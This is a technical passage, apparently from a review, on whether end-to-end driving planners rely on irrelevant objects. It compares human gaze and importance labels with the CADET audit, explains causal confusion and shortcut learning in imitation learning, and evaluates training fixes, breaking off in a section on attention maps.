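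Other studies find more agreement. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention* (2026) reports that the regions a model picks out in safety-relevant scenes broadly match where people look. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf models predict where people look when they search a picture, even if the target isn't there. It notes that any use in driving would need validation on moving scenes.

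*最新研究:清华AIR团队揭示人类与智驾算法视觉注意力的本质差异* (青山, 2026), a Chinese press report, describes a Tsinghua University team's comparison of expert and novice drivers with driving algorithms, including UniAD. The team reportedly concluded that the main difference is in the meaning people give to what they see, and much less in where they look. That would reconcile some of these results, since two heat maps can cover the same van even when only one viewer has worked out that its door is about to open.

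The two experiments by Ryu and Wallraven's group test predictions about other people's driving. They don't measure whether a planned path depends on the objects that drivers look at, so they are only indirect evidence about planners.

### What people call important

Asking people which objects matter avoids some of the problems with using gaze. *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) used 409 clips of simulated drives in CARLA, each 13 seconds long and seen from above. The researchers hired 188 people with US driving licences to draw boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they had to take over at the end of the clip. At least five people marked each clip. An object counted as important if three or more people chose it and as unimportant if at most one did, and the researchers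 left out objects with two votes. This produced 642 important objects, including 45 pedestrians.

They then ran an object removal test on LAV, a learned driving model that uses lidar. They deleted the laser points that belonged to one vehicle at a time and checked whether the vehicles whose removal changed LAV's plan most were the ones people had marked as important. Their measure, average precision, is 1 if every important object ranks above every unimportant one. Giving all objects the same score yields 0.159, roughly the share of objects that people marked.

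| Way of ranking the objects | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Shift in the plan when the object is removed | 0.466 |
| Attention weights of PlanT, another learned planner | 0.572 |
| Risk of collision if a vehicle stops, speeds up or changes lane | 0.621 |
| Closeness to the car | 0.630 |
| Removal and collision risk combined, with closeness for pedestrians | 0.710 |

Objects' distance from the car would have matched people's judgement of their importance better than LAV's own responses did. Some of this mismatch may come from errors by LAV. In one clip, erasing a black truck made it plan to slow down, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to an error in the predicted trajectory. But the labels and the removal test also measure different things. The annotators marked objects that *might* come to matter, while a removal test finds objects that affect the current plan. Agreement rose a great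 deal when the researchers added the collision checks, which test what would happen if another vehicle did something unexpected. So not every disagreement with the labels is an error by the planner.

Lusvarghi and colleagues make the opposite criticism of human labels, that they can overstate an object's importance. In one of their simulated scenes, a car drives straight across a junction at 50 km/h while another vehicle stops to let it through. Adding the other vehicle to the empty junction doesn't change the car's plan, so they call that vehicle irrelevant. They note that annotators would mark such a vehicle as important, and conclude that common sense may not capture what an autonomous car needs.

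I think the annotators have the better of this one.

The simulator gave the planner the other vehicle's true path for the next ten seconds, which showed that the vehicle would stop. Neither a driver at a real junction nor a planner working from cameras has that certainty, so it would be sensible for either to be ready to brake.

If only the objects that made a driver stop count as relevant, relevance depends on what the driver did, but someone still has to decide from the recording which object caused the stop.

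### What could physically affect the car

Gaze and labels both depend on people. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this dependence in *CADET*, with a method that flags objects a planner relies on heavily despite their low physical relevance. The method doesn't require retraining the planner, but it does require access to the planner's internals.

The method suits planners such as SparseDrive, which represent each detected road user as a separate vector, called an agent query. Guo and colleagues blank one query at a time and run the planning stage again, so they don't have to repaint any pictures. If $r_i$ is the resulting change in the plan for object $i$, its influence is

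$$\tilde I_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}$$

The most influential object in a frame therefore always gets 1, and the others get a fraction of that.

The physical prior, $\rho_i$, is a number from 0 to 1 for how plausible it is that the object could affect the car:

$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i)\cdot \omega_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence that the object is there, and $\pi_i$ measures how much the object, or its predicted movement over a short time, overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. The term $\tau_i$ measures urgency as $1 - \text{TTC}_i/T_{\max}$, with a minimum of zero, where TTC is the time to collision. If $T_{\max}$ were 5 seconds, an object 2 seconds from a collision would get 0.6, and a parked car beside the road would get 0. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the type of object and is higher for pedestrians and cyclists.

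The two numbers combine into a score:

$$\text{PCR}_i = \tilde I_i\,(1-\rho_i)\,(1+\lambda\sigma_i)$$

The last factor raises the score of an object whose influence varies with weather, road type or time of day, where $\sigma_i$ measures the variation and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A hard gate then sets the score to zero whenever the prior is 0.6 or more, so that the method never flags a plausible hazard. It flags any other object that scores above 0.5.

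Guo and colleagues first tried this on SpurGen, a set of 400 synthetic scenes with a simple mock planner. They programmed the planner to brake for real hazards, but also for mailboxes and, when the sun is out, for billboards. The table shows the formula applied to each category's average influence and prior, without the last factor.

| Object | Influence | Prior | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
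| Vehicle in the path or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 | Protected |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0 | Protected |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not flagged |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Not flagged on average |

The mailbox has more influence on the planner than the vehicle does, so influence alone is not enough to distinguish a mistaken response from a sensible one. The billboard's average influence is low because the planner mostly ignores billboards at night and in rain. If nearly all of that influence comes from the sunny third of the scenes, the average in those scenes is about 0.75, which is high enough to be flagged.

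The gate changes no result at the standard settings. Guo and colleagues say that the variation factor has no effect on SpurGen, because an audit of single frames can't measure it. Without that factor, an object with a prior of 0.6 can score at most 0.4, which is already below the threshold for a flag.

The method can also flag a sensible response as a mistake. If the detector reports a pedestrian directly in the car's path with only 40% confidence, the prior is 0.4 before any extra weight for pedestrians. If that pedestrian then influences the planner more than anything else in the frame, the score is 0.6 and the method flags the response as a mistake.

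### How good is the evidence for CADET?

On SpurGen, 95% of the objects CADET flagged were ones the planner wrongly relied on, and CADET found 89% of all such objects, for an F1 of 0.92. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92% of them, but only 34% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.50. Flagging every object with a low prior gave an F1 of 0.31, because it also flagged hundreds of trees that the planner already ignored.

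These results show that both ingredients are necessary and that the method tolerates noisy detections, but not that the prior is correct on real streets. Guo and colleagues built the mock planner to brake properly for vehicles and pedestrians in or entering the corridor, and improperly for objects beside it. The prior is based on almost the same distinction. SpurGen has no scene in which something beside the road is a good reason to slow down, so the method's score could not drop for misjudging one.

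The audit of SparseDrive is a harder test because nobody planted the errors. It covered 81 frames from nuScenes and 4,016 agent queries. Blanking a relevant agent (one with a prior of at least 0.6) changed the plan by an average of 0.046 of its size, compared with 0.005 for an irrelevant agent (one with a prior below 0.2). SparseDrive relied about 9.5 times as much on the average relevant agent as on the average irrelevant one, which is reassuring. By the same measure, the invented bollard's average shift of 0.4 m would be about 0.034.

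Guo and colleagues also looked at the most influential irrelevant agent in each frame. The influence of these agents averaged 0.048, slightly more than the average for relevant agents. The researchers conclude that SparseDrive sometimes relies as much on an irrelevant agent as on a relevant one.

This comparison is between a maximum and a mean. The audit found only 64 relevant agents across all 81 frames, but roughly 40 irrelevant ones per frame. The largest of 40 numbers will be well above their average. If the influence of irrelevant agents followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the largest of 40 would average about 0.021. The observed 0.048 is more than twice that, so a few irrelevant agents probably do have unusual influence. But a fair test would compare the strongest irrelevant agent with the strongest relevant one in the same frame.

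A similar problem affects the 150 agents that CADET flagged. Their average influence was higher than that of the relevant agents (0.056 against 0.041, in raw units), but CADET had picked them partly for their high influence. It also scales influence within each frame, so the agent with the most influence gets a 1 even if removing it barely moves the plan. In the frames with no relevant agent, at least 17 of the 81, some other agent gets the 1, and CADET flags it unless its prior is close to the gate.

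Blanking a query also creates an unfamiliar input, as black shapes do in edited photographs. SparseDrive never received a zeroed vector in place of a road user during normal use, so part of the change may come from the odd input. Blanking queries that correspond to nothing in the scene would give a baseline for this effect, but the audit doesn't include that test.

### Masking the flagged agents

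Guo and colleagues then masked the flagged agents while the planner was running. In one SpurGen scene, the mock planner braked for three objects beside the road and planned to cover 23.0 m. With those objects masked, it planned to cover 35.9 m along a clear lane. Across the scenes with planted errors, masking also made the planner more stable when the researchers inserted a new irrelevant object, raising its stability score from 0.82 to 0.97.

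However, a filter can make a planner stable simply by deleting many objects. Masking every object with a low prior scored 0.99 for stability, but it deleted 67% of all objects, compared with 13% for CADET. The researchers also point out a flaw in the obvious stability test, which deletes all the physically irrelevant objects and checks whether the plan changes. A planner whose filter has already deleted those objects gets a perfect score whether or not the filter was right.

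On SparseDrive the benefits were much smaller. The stability score rose from 0.887 to 0.896. This score used the version of the measure that has this flaw, because real frames have no labels showing which objects are irrelevant. Meanwhile, the average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.89 m to 0.96 m, and the collision rate rose from 0.00% to 0.08%.

Guo and colleagues take the small change in distance as proof that open-loop error does not reveal what a planner relies on. Good independent evidence shows that this measure is weak, including the strong results of the planner that used ego status alone. But the error rose by about 8%, which we would also expect if some of the flagged agents carried useful information. For example, a car waiting in a side road is outside the corridor but may still explain why the human driver slowed down.

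The researchers also interpret the measure inconsistently. When they masked agents by influence alone, the distance rose to 0.99 m, and they count this larger rise against that approach. If a rise of 0.10 m is a sign of damage, a rise of 0.07 m can't be a sign that the measure detects nothing. Masking the same number of randomly chosen irrelevant agents in SparseDrive would help separate the explanations, as would running the masked planner in closed loop, which Guo and colleagues list as future work.

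### Objects that matter because of something else

Suppose a ball rolls out from between two parked cars. While it is heading for the car's lane, its predicted path overlaps the corridor, and its prior may be high if the detector reports it. Once it has crossed and is rolling away, the overlap and the urgency both drop to zero. By CADET's standard, continuing to slow down at that point is a mistake, but a driving instructor would want the car to keep slowing down because a child may be running after the ball.

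The ball is useful as evidence of a possible hazard, regardless of whether it could damage the car. Good drivers often respond to this kind of evidence. For example, they slow down when a car in the next lane brakes for no visible reason, or when people are getting off a bus on the far side of the road.

*Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) presents a dataset of 523 video scenarios of developing hazards. The largest group, with 153 scenarios, involves hidden road users whose possible presence can be guessed from the road layout or from how somebody else reacts. Another 75 contain visible signals that imply a hazard. The median time between the warning sign and the risk was 1.63 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about 14 m. The scenarios were chosen because they contain hazards, so these proportions don't show how common such scenes are on ordinary drives. But a standard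 based only on collisions with visible objects would leave out a class of good reasons to respond.

The prior also gives no weight to a child standing at the kerb. The child isn't moving and isn't in the corridor, so the overlap and the urgency are both zero. The extra weight for pedestrians doesn't help, because it multiplies zero. A traffic light would get zero as well, since it is fixed in place and outside the corridor. CADET's SparseDrive audit doesn't score traffic lights, because it only covers road users. For the same reason, it can't assess building facades and other scenery, which Guo and colleagues use to introduce the problem.

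How much these errors matter depends on how the flags are used. If an engineer reviews them, a wrong flag wastes a few minutes. If the car masks flagged objects while driving, a wrong flag keeps it from responding cautiously to the ball or the child.

### Sorting the responses

None of the three standards is enough alone, but each can help. The physical prior takes little compute and can narrow thousands of responses to a few hundred suspicious ones. People can then check those for reasons that aren't visible in the geometry, such as a traffic rule or a hidden child. Gaze is the least useful for a final judgement, but reviewers can use it to find objects they hadn't thought of.

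A shift in the plan that is no larger than those produced by reruns and control edits is measurement noise. A larger shift is sensible if a careful driver would have a reason to allow for the object, given what was visible at the time, and the plan moves in a direction that fits that reason. A shift that fails either condition is mistaken if it worsens clearance, braking, progress or obedience to traffic rules, and harmless if it leaves all of them practically unchanged.

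| Response | Category |
|---|---|
| A bollard shifts the plan by 0.4 m, but reruns often differ by 0.6 m | Measurement noise |
| The same shift, with reruns within 0.25 m and nothing else on the road | Harmless |
| The same shift, towards an oncoming lorry near the centre line | Mistaken |
| The plan stays slow after a ball has crossed the road | Sensible |
| The plan slows sharply for a mailbox beside a clear lane | Mistaken |
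| The plan steers towards a pedestrian in the road | Mistaken |

Most published cases are hard to classify. The roadside fixture that ranked above a pedestrian in the Alpamayo 1 study can't go in any row, because Panda and colleagues didn't measure a noise floor. They also describe a frame in which erasing either of two cars brought the model's best trajectory about 2 m closer to the human path, and suggest that the model relied on those cars too much. This is a better candidate for a mistake, because erasing either car substantially improved the plan. But it is the most extreme of 2,975 cases, and other paths may have been as safe as the human one.

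SparseDrive's responses to the flagged agents are somewhere between harmless and mistaken, and some are probably sensible. Someone would have to look at each scene and let the planner drive through it to tell which are which.

The categories apply to single responses, but a response that is harmless in one situation may be dangerous in another. A planner that slows by 2 km/h beside every mailbox does no harm on an empty street, but it could cause a collision on a fast road with a lorry close behind. A developer who finds one harmless case therefore still needs to test the planner's response to mailboxes at other speeds and in other traffic.

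## Why does training teach a model to use cues that drivers ignore?

A planner can learn to slow down for mailboxes even if every driver in its training data drove perfectly. Imitation learning rewards the planner for using anything in its input that helps predict the driver's next action, whether or not the driver was reacting to it.

### A mailbox that predicts braking

Suppose most of the mailboxes in one town stand near pedestrian crossings. Drivers there often brake at crossings and ignore the mailboxes. The invented counts below cover 1,000 recorded moments.

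| Place | Mailbox in view | Moments | Driver brakes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a crossing | Yes | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Near a crossing | No | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Elsewhere | Yes | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Elsewhere | No | 720 | 36 | 5% |
| All places | Yes | 230 | 94 | 41% |
| All places | No | 770 | 66 | 9% |

Near a crossing, drivers brake equally often with and without a mailbox in view, and the same is true elsewhere. But over all the recordings, they brake in 41% of the moments with a mailbox and only 9% of those without one. The reason is that a crossing affects both what is in the picture and what the driver does:

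$$\text{scene (mailbox in view)} \;\longleftarrow\; \text{context (crossing nearby)} \;\longrightarrow\; \text{action (braking)}$$

A shared cause of this kind is called a confounder. The mailbox did not cause the braking, so removing it would not have changed what any driver did. But the recordings contain only scenes and actions, not which parts of a scene caused the driver to act.

The mailbox helps the network predict braking only because the network sometimes fails to recognise a crossing, for example when the paint has worn away or a van blocks the view. Suppose it misses half of the crossings, whether or not there is a mailbox. When it detects no crossing, drivers brake 32% of the time with a mailbox in view and 7% of the time without one, so the most accurate prediction it can make depends on the mailbox. Ten times as many recordings from the same town would give the same percentages.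 In a town where mailboxes stand outside houses instead of near crossings, relying on them would make the network's predictions less accurate.

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. In imitation learning, this is often called causal confusion, because the network treats something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

### The brake light on the dashboard

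The idea goes back to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Its best-known example is a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, filmed from inside the car. The first network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The dashboard is blacked out in the second network's images. The light predicts braking very well, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. But on the road, the first network brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only if the car is braking, so the network never starts to brake. It therefore drives worse than the second network, despite having more information.

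Unlike the mailbox, the light is a consequence of braking, but the causal diagrams for the two are much the same. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), the hazard that made the driver brake is a hidden common cause of both the light and the braking.

Developers usually test a trained network on recordings it hasn't seen, but this doesn't catch the problem, because the same expert made those recordings and the cue still predicts the expert's actions in them. De Haan and colleagues showed this in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In Pong, a network with this cue predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than a network without it, but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's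 past positions predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with a wide spread).

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two forms of the problem in driving. In the inertia problem, a model that receives its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a model that receives its recent history learns to repeat its last action. According to the paper, each case has so far needed its own fix or a laborious procedure in which the expert keeps labelling new situations during training. Nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

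### Speed instead of cameras

The best-documented case in end-to-end driving is reliance on ego status, the data about the car's own motion, such as its speed. When Li and colleagues blanked the camera images given to VAD, the model's average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. It rose to 6.16 m when they set the speed input to zero.

A wrong speed should change the plan, so the larger number isn't a fault in itself. Li and colleagues found clearer evidence of how the speed input affects learning when they trained a simple planner of their own with and without ego status. With ego status, the training error fell much faster, but the features the planner computed from the images were concentrated around and often behind the car, rather than on the road ahead as they were without it. The researchers conclude that the planner with ego status had learned almost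 nothing useful from the images. Nearly three quarters of the driving in the dataset is straight ahead, so speed already accounts for most of what the expert does next, leaving little error from which the network could learn about anything else.

VAD was using its cameras for something, because blanking them raised the rate at which its plans hit the kerb from 2.5% to 3.7%, and the rate of collisions with other road users from 0.33% to 0.54%. Its average distance, the most popular measure at the time, barely changed.

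Newer models still depend heavily on their own motion, as Cercola and colleagues found for Alpamayo 1.5.

### Construction cones and parked cars

The clearest evidence that training produces such dependencies comes from PlanT 2.0, the planner that takes a list of objects instead of images. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) changed one thing at a time in simulated scenes and ran the planner again. Because the planner doesn't use images, they didn't have to edit any, and a failure of perception can't explain their results.

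Construction sites in the CARLA simulator vary very little. Each has a warning sign with cones behind it. When the researchers deleted the cones and left the sign, the planner no longer reacted to the obstacle. When they moved the whole site into the opposite lane or to the side of the road, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. Drivers respond to cones too, but the planner's mistake is responding to their presence regardless of their position.

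No driver would use the car's own rotation to judge whether the road is clear. When a car has to pull out around an obstacle while traffic is coming the other way, the expert starts to turn only once there is a gap. In the training data, a car at an angle to its lane therefore had a clear road ahead. The researchers manually rotated the car in four such scenes, with the oncoming traffic still there. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed.

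In another scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the planner. The planner's output covers the next two seconds, so the training target includes the expert's braking before the parked car moves. CARLA uses an arrangement of parked cars that occurs only in this scenario, and the planner learned to brake in response to it, before any car pulls out. But the simulator sets when the parked car pulls out based on the approaching car's speed, so braking early delays the move and creates a situation absent from training. At less than 6 m from the parked car, the planner predicts that it will continue at 36 km/h, which leads to a collision.

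The expert in all these cases was PDM-Lite, a rule-based program with perfect knowledge of the simulated scene. It changes lanes along nearly the same curve every time, and the training data include only its successful drives. Human drivers are less regular, and some pull out too early and have to stop halfway. The link between rotation and a clear road would probably be weaker in recordings of people, but Gerstenecker and colleagues didn't test a planner trained on them. They warn that some of the failures may be specific to CARLA or to this expert. They demonstrate most of the effects in only a few scenes, so it isn't clear how common the effects are.

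Despite these shortcuts, PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes on which the expert scores 97.0.

The same group then built *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark for failures of this kind. They paired 100 familiar routes with altered versions and tested seven driving models on both. The road, traffic and goal stay the same within each pair (*BLUE*, 2026), so the difference in score isolates the effect of the alteration. The success rate fell by 22.8% on average on the altered routes. But the alterations include crossing animals and fully blocked roads as well as irrelevant visual changes, so the average doesn't measure reliance on irrelevant cues alone.

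### Deleting the cars that people call irrelevant

An earlier study, *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), used 20-second recordings of real traffic from Waymo's cars. Five people watched each recording and marked every road user that influenced the car. A road user counted as relevant if at least one of them marked it, and by this standard an average of 87% were irrelevant. The researchers then deleted all the irrelevant road users at once and reran several motion forecasting models. These models predict the car's path from a map and a list of tracked road users, so the results may not carry over to models that plan from camera images.

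Each forecaster outputs six candidate paths, and its error is the distance between the best of them and the path the car actually took. Deleting the irrelevant road users changed this error by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 m, or 25–38% of the original error. These figures count decreases in error as well as increases, so they overstate how much worse the predictions became. For MultiPath++, the forecaster with the largest relative change, the average error rose only 5%, from 0.376 m to 0.395 m. The prediction improved in 43% of scenes.

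Much of the effect also comes from how many road users the researchers deleted. When they deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the error changed by 0.051 m on average, compared with 0.145 m when they deleted the relevant ones. The forecasters therefore depended much more on the average relevant road user than on the average irrelevant one. But deleting all the irrelevant ones had nearly as large an effect, 0.131 m, and in rare scenes the error changed by as much as 8 m.

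### Rival explanations

A model may respond to an apparently irrelevant object because the object is useful in a way that people overlook. In some scenes Roelofs and colleagues examined, deleting the apparently irrelevant cars made the forecasting models predict paths that broke the rules of the road layout. They suggest that the models had used other cars to work out where the road was, even though the models also had a map. A row of parked cars shows where the edge of the road is, but people who mark only the cars that influenced the driver would leave it out. The mailbox is similarly useful where the crossing's paint has worn away. Whether such a response is a mistake depends on how reliable the cue is where the car will drive.

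The expert may also have reacted to something the model can't see. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the network can reduce its training error only by linking the braking to something it can see, such as the van. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) changed the PDM-Lite expert to reduce this mismatch. The new version ignores road users outside the model's camera view, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and keeps larger margins. They then trained the same model on the same amount of data from each expert. With the new expert's data, the model's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a set of CARLA routes about 2 km long, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive, although the new expert drove no better than the old one. The mismatch can evidently lower a model's driving scores a lot. But the researchers changed several things at once and didn't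 measure responses to particular objects, so the result doesn't show how many false cues came from hidden hazards.

Too little variety in the training data can also cause failures even when the model responds to the right object. When Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the car closer to an obstacle than it had been in training, PlanT 2.0 planned the same gentle lane change it had memorised, and the car would have hit the obstacle.

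Finally, the network may be sensitive to an object without having learned anything about it. A network's output tends to change a little whenever its input changes, because training does not force it to stay the same. Deleting objects can also produce unusually empty scenes. Roelofs and colleagues found that predictions changed more as they deleted more irrelevant road users, which fits this explanation. But they also found that forecasting models that had overfitted their training data were more sensitive, as we would expect if the sensitivity came from learned cues.

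The direction of the response can help decide between these explanations. If a planner has learned to brake for mailboxes, it should usually plan to go faster when the mailbox disappears. Without a learned cue, the change could go either way. PlanT 2.0 responded consistently to rotation, planning a higher speed in all four scenes when the car was turned. Panda and colleagues don't report the direction of the response for each type of object, so the question remains open for Alpamayo 1. Causal confusion is therefore a plausible explanation for the roadside fixture's influence, but there is no direct evidence for it.

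### More varied recordings

Several changes to training might prevent these dependencies. To tell whether one works, researchers need to alter the cue and check whether the plan still changes in response. Most studies report only a driving score, which can rise for other reasons.

In the mailbox example, adding recordings in which mailboxes and crossings occur separately would help. Roelofs and colleagues tried something similar by adding copies of training scenes with some of the irrelevant road users removed. The forecaster's error fell from 0.395 m to 0.373 m, but its relative sensitivity to deleting irrelevant road users fell only from 38.0% to 37.0%. The method also needed human labels for about 30,000 scenes. In a separate experiment, they randomly dropped stationary road users, which requires no labels, and sensitivity fell from 25.1% to 22.3%. Training on more of the original data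 also reduced sensitivity.

PlanT 2.0's training data already included examples with the car slightly shifted and rotated. This weakened the rotation shortcut but did not remove it at larger angles. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied obstacles and less predictable experts, but leave testing these changes to future work.

More data may not eliminate some shortcuts. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a case in which a network can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying one of its inputs. Copying then solves the training problem perfectly, however many examples there are.

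### Taking inputs away

Removing an input stops a model from depending on it, but the model may then rely on another shortcut. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's current speed out of PlanT 2.0's input because early versions drove worse with it, which they attribute to causal confusion. The planner then seems to have inferred the car's speed from the speed limit. In a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, raising the limit from 50 to 120 km/h moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian, as if the car were going faster and needed more room to brake.

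Nguyen and colleagues' model sometimes steered straight for its target point, a coordinate further along the route, regardless of the traffic in between. They kept the point as an input but removed a late stage of the network that had given it too much influence, and the score on Longest6 v2 rose from 34.1 to 40.7. Supplying three points along the route instead of one raised the score to 42.1.

In this case, some evidence beyond the score suggests that the dependency weakened. The model became less sensitive to the exact position of the target point. It also strayed from its route more often, because it no longer snapped back towards the point after drifting away. This means that the shortcut had been helping the model recover from its own errors.

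### Guiding attention towards relevant objects

Another approach is to add a second training objective that teaches the network to attend to the relevant parts of the image. In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used masks that highlight vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders. During training, a penalty increases as the network's attention departs from the mask. The trained model doesn't need the masks.

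With a model trained on 14 hours of simulated driving, adding the masks raised the share of routes completed from 41% to 79%. With 55 hours, the share rose only from 70% to 73%, which is within the variation between runs, although the model committed fewer infractions. The two experiments used different test towns, but the pattern suggests that the masks mainly make up for a shortage of data. A simulator can supply the masks directly, whereas on real roads another network would have to produce them. When the researchers added artificial errors to the masks, the model trained on 14 hours still completed 71% of its routes.

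Porres and colleagues did not erase any objects to see whether the plan had stopped depending on them. The new attention maps are easier to interpret, but attention weights are a doubtful guide to what a model relies on. The masks also treat all vehicles within a set distance alike, so training with them can't teach the model to disregard a parked car.

In *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*, Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019) recorded where people looked while driving in virtual reality and trained a network to predict it. The network rarely predicted that people would look at trees or mailboxes. The researchers then blacked out everything outside the predicted areas of each picture before giving it to a driving model.

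A model trained only on the blacked-out pictures, which hid most of the irrelevant objects, was slightly less accurate at predicting the expert's controls than one trained on the originals, with an average error of 0.0168 against 0.0153. A model with two branches, one for each version of the picture, reduced the error to 0.0114, but its input still included the irrelevant objects. Some of its advantage may come from having a second branch, since the researchers didn't test a two-branch model with the original picture in both.

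Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *GABRIL* by training networks to match the gaze of human players in 15 Atari games. They ran each game with and without a planted false cue, a symbol showing the previous action. Across the games, the cue lowered scores by an average of about 30% for ordinary imitation and about 22% for their method. Gaze guidance therefore reduced dependence on the cue but left most of it in place.

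In CARLA, the same method improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones, but the researchers trained only one model per method and didn't add a false cue. Eye tracking makes data more expensive to collect, though in two of the games the method still worked reasonably well when only a fifth of the recordings had gaze data. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, since gaze shows where the expert looked, not which past actions to disregard.

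### Adjusting for context

If the confounder is known, a standard formula from causal inference can remove its influence:

$$P(Y \mid do(S=s)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S=s, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Here $S$ is the scene feature, $Y$ the action and $Z$ the context, and $do$ means that somebody sets the feature by hand instead of observing it. In the mailbox example, 20% of moments are near crossings. Drivers brake in 60% of those moments and in 5% of the others. The formula gives a braking probability of 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 16% with or without a mailbox, so the mailbox's apparent effect disappears.

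No one gives the network a list of confounders, so *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) approximates one by running a trained VAD model over the whole training set and sorting its internal features into 19 clusters, which stand for typical contexts. It then trains a new model with added modules that estimate how much of each feature the context predicts and reduce that part. But if no cluster corresponds to "near a crossing", the adjustment won't reduce the mailbox's influence.

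CausalVAD builds on VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD. It reduced the average distance from the human path from VAD-tiny's 0.74 m to 0.54 m, and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. It runs almost as fast as VAD-tiny but must be trained from scratch. Tang and colleagues also tested how much the two models rely on speed by giving them false speed values.

| Speed given to the model | VAD-tiny, distance from human path (m) | CausalVAD, distance from human path (m) |
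|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Zero | 6.94 | 4.80 |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 | 2.84 |
| One and a half times the true speed | 4.08 | 3.26 |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 | 6.01 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that their training reduces the dependence on ego status. The table supports this, but the reduction is modest at plausible speeds. Setting the speed to zero adds 4.26 m to CausalVAD's error, about a third less than the 6.20 m it adds to VAD-tiny's. Halving the speed or raising it by half adds about a fifth to a quarter less error to CausalVAD than to VAD-tiny. In all three cases, the two models' errors grow by about the same proportion. The improvement is large only at the absurd speed of 100 m/s. The main experiments don't include an object removal test, so they provide no direct evidence about mailboxes or bollards.

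### Learning from consequences

In closed-loop reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulator and learns from rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. It no longer has to match an expert, so it is less likely to pick up the expert's habits. A planner that sped up whenever the car was at an angle would hit oncoming traffic and lose reward. But braking for a mailbox delays the car by only a few seconds, and may even increase the reward if the simulator also places mailboxes near crossings. Reinforcement learning should therefore be better at removing dangerous shortcuts than harmless ones, but only if the dangerous situations occur during training.

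The available scores don't settle whether reinforcement learning keeps a planner from using these cues. Gerstenecker and colleagues reported in 2025 that CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, scored 64 on Longest6 v2, against 74.7 for PlanT 2.0, which learns by imitation. On Bench2Drive, Think2Drive, which also learns by reinforcement, scored 91.9 against PlanT 2.0's 92.4. All three planners receive perfect information about the scene. Among models that use sensors, Raw2Drive, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 71.4 on Bench2Drive, while TFv6, an imitation model that Nguyen and colleagues trained on an enlarged version of their dataset, scored 95. None of these comparisons involved moving the cones or rotating the car. Reinforcement learning can also be slower to train. PlanT 2.0 trained in about six hours on two older graphics cards, and its developers say Think2Drive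 needs far more computing power.

De Haan and colleagues combined imitation with a small amount of feedback from driving. They first trained one network to imitate the expert with random subsets of its inputs switched off. They then let it act with different subsets switched off and used the rewards to find the subset that worked best. If this search switches off the brake light, the network can no longer depend on it. They report that a version that queries the expert instead of using rewards needs orders of magnitude fewer queries than the standard method. But the search requires an input that is already divided into factors, with the brake light as one of them. A camera image isn't divided this way, so someone would first have to separate the mailbox from the rest of the street.

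## Do attention maps or the model's own explanations show what it responds to?

A removal test requires editing the scene and rerunning the model for every object. Two common substitutes take less work: displaying the attention weights that the model already computes, and reading the reasons that a vision-language-action model writes alongside its plan. Either can point to an object that has little effect on the plan or miss one that has a large effect.

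### What an attention weight measures

A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens. In PlanT 2.0, the planner that takes a list of objects instead of images, each road user and each point of the output has its own token. In every layer, each token takes in a mixture of information from the others, and the attention weights are the proportions of that mixture. A weight of 0.3 on a cyclist means 30% of the mixture comes from the cyclist's token. But that information may contain little that affects the plan, or later layers may not use it.

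PlanT 2.0 has eight layers, each with eight sets of attention weights, so 64 weights link each object to each output point. The simplest way to combine them is to average the eight in the last layer. Another is to sum all 64. A third, rollout, traces information through the layers by multiplying the weights along each route, and accounts for the part of each token that passes through a layer unchanged.

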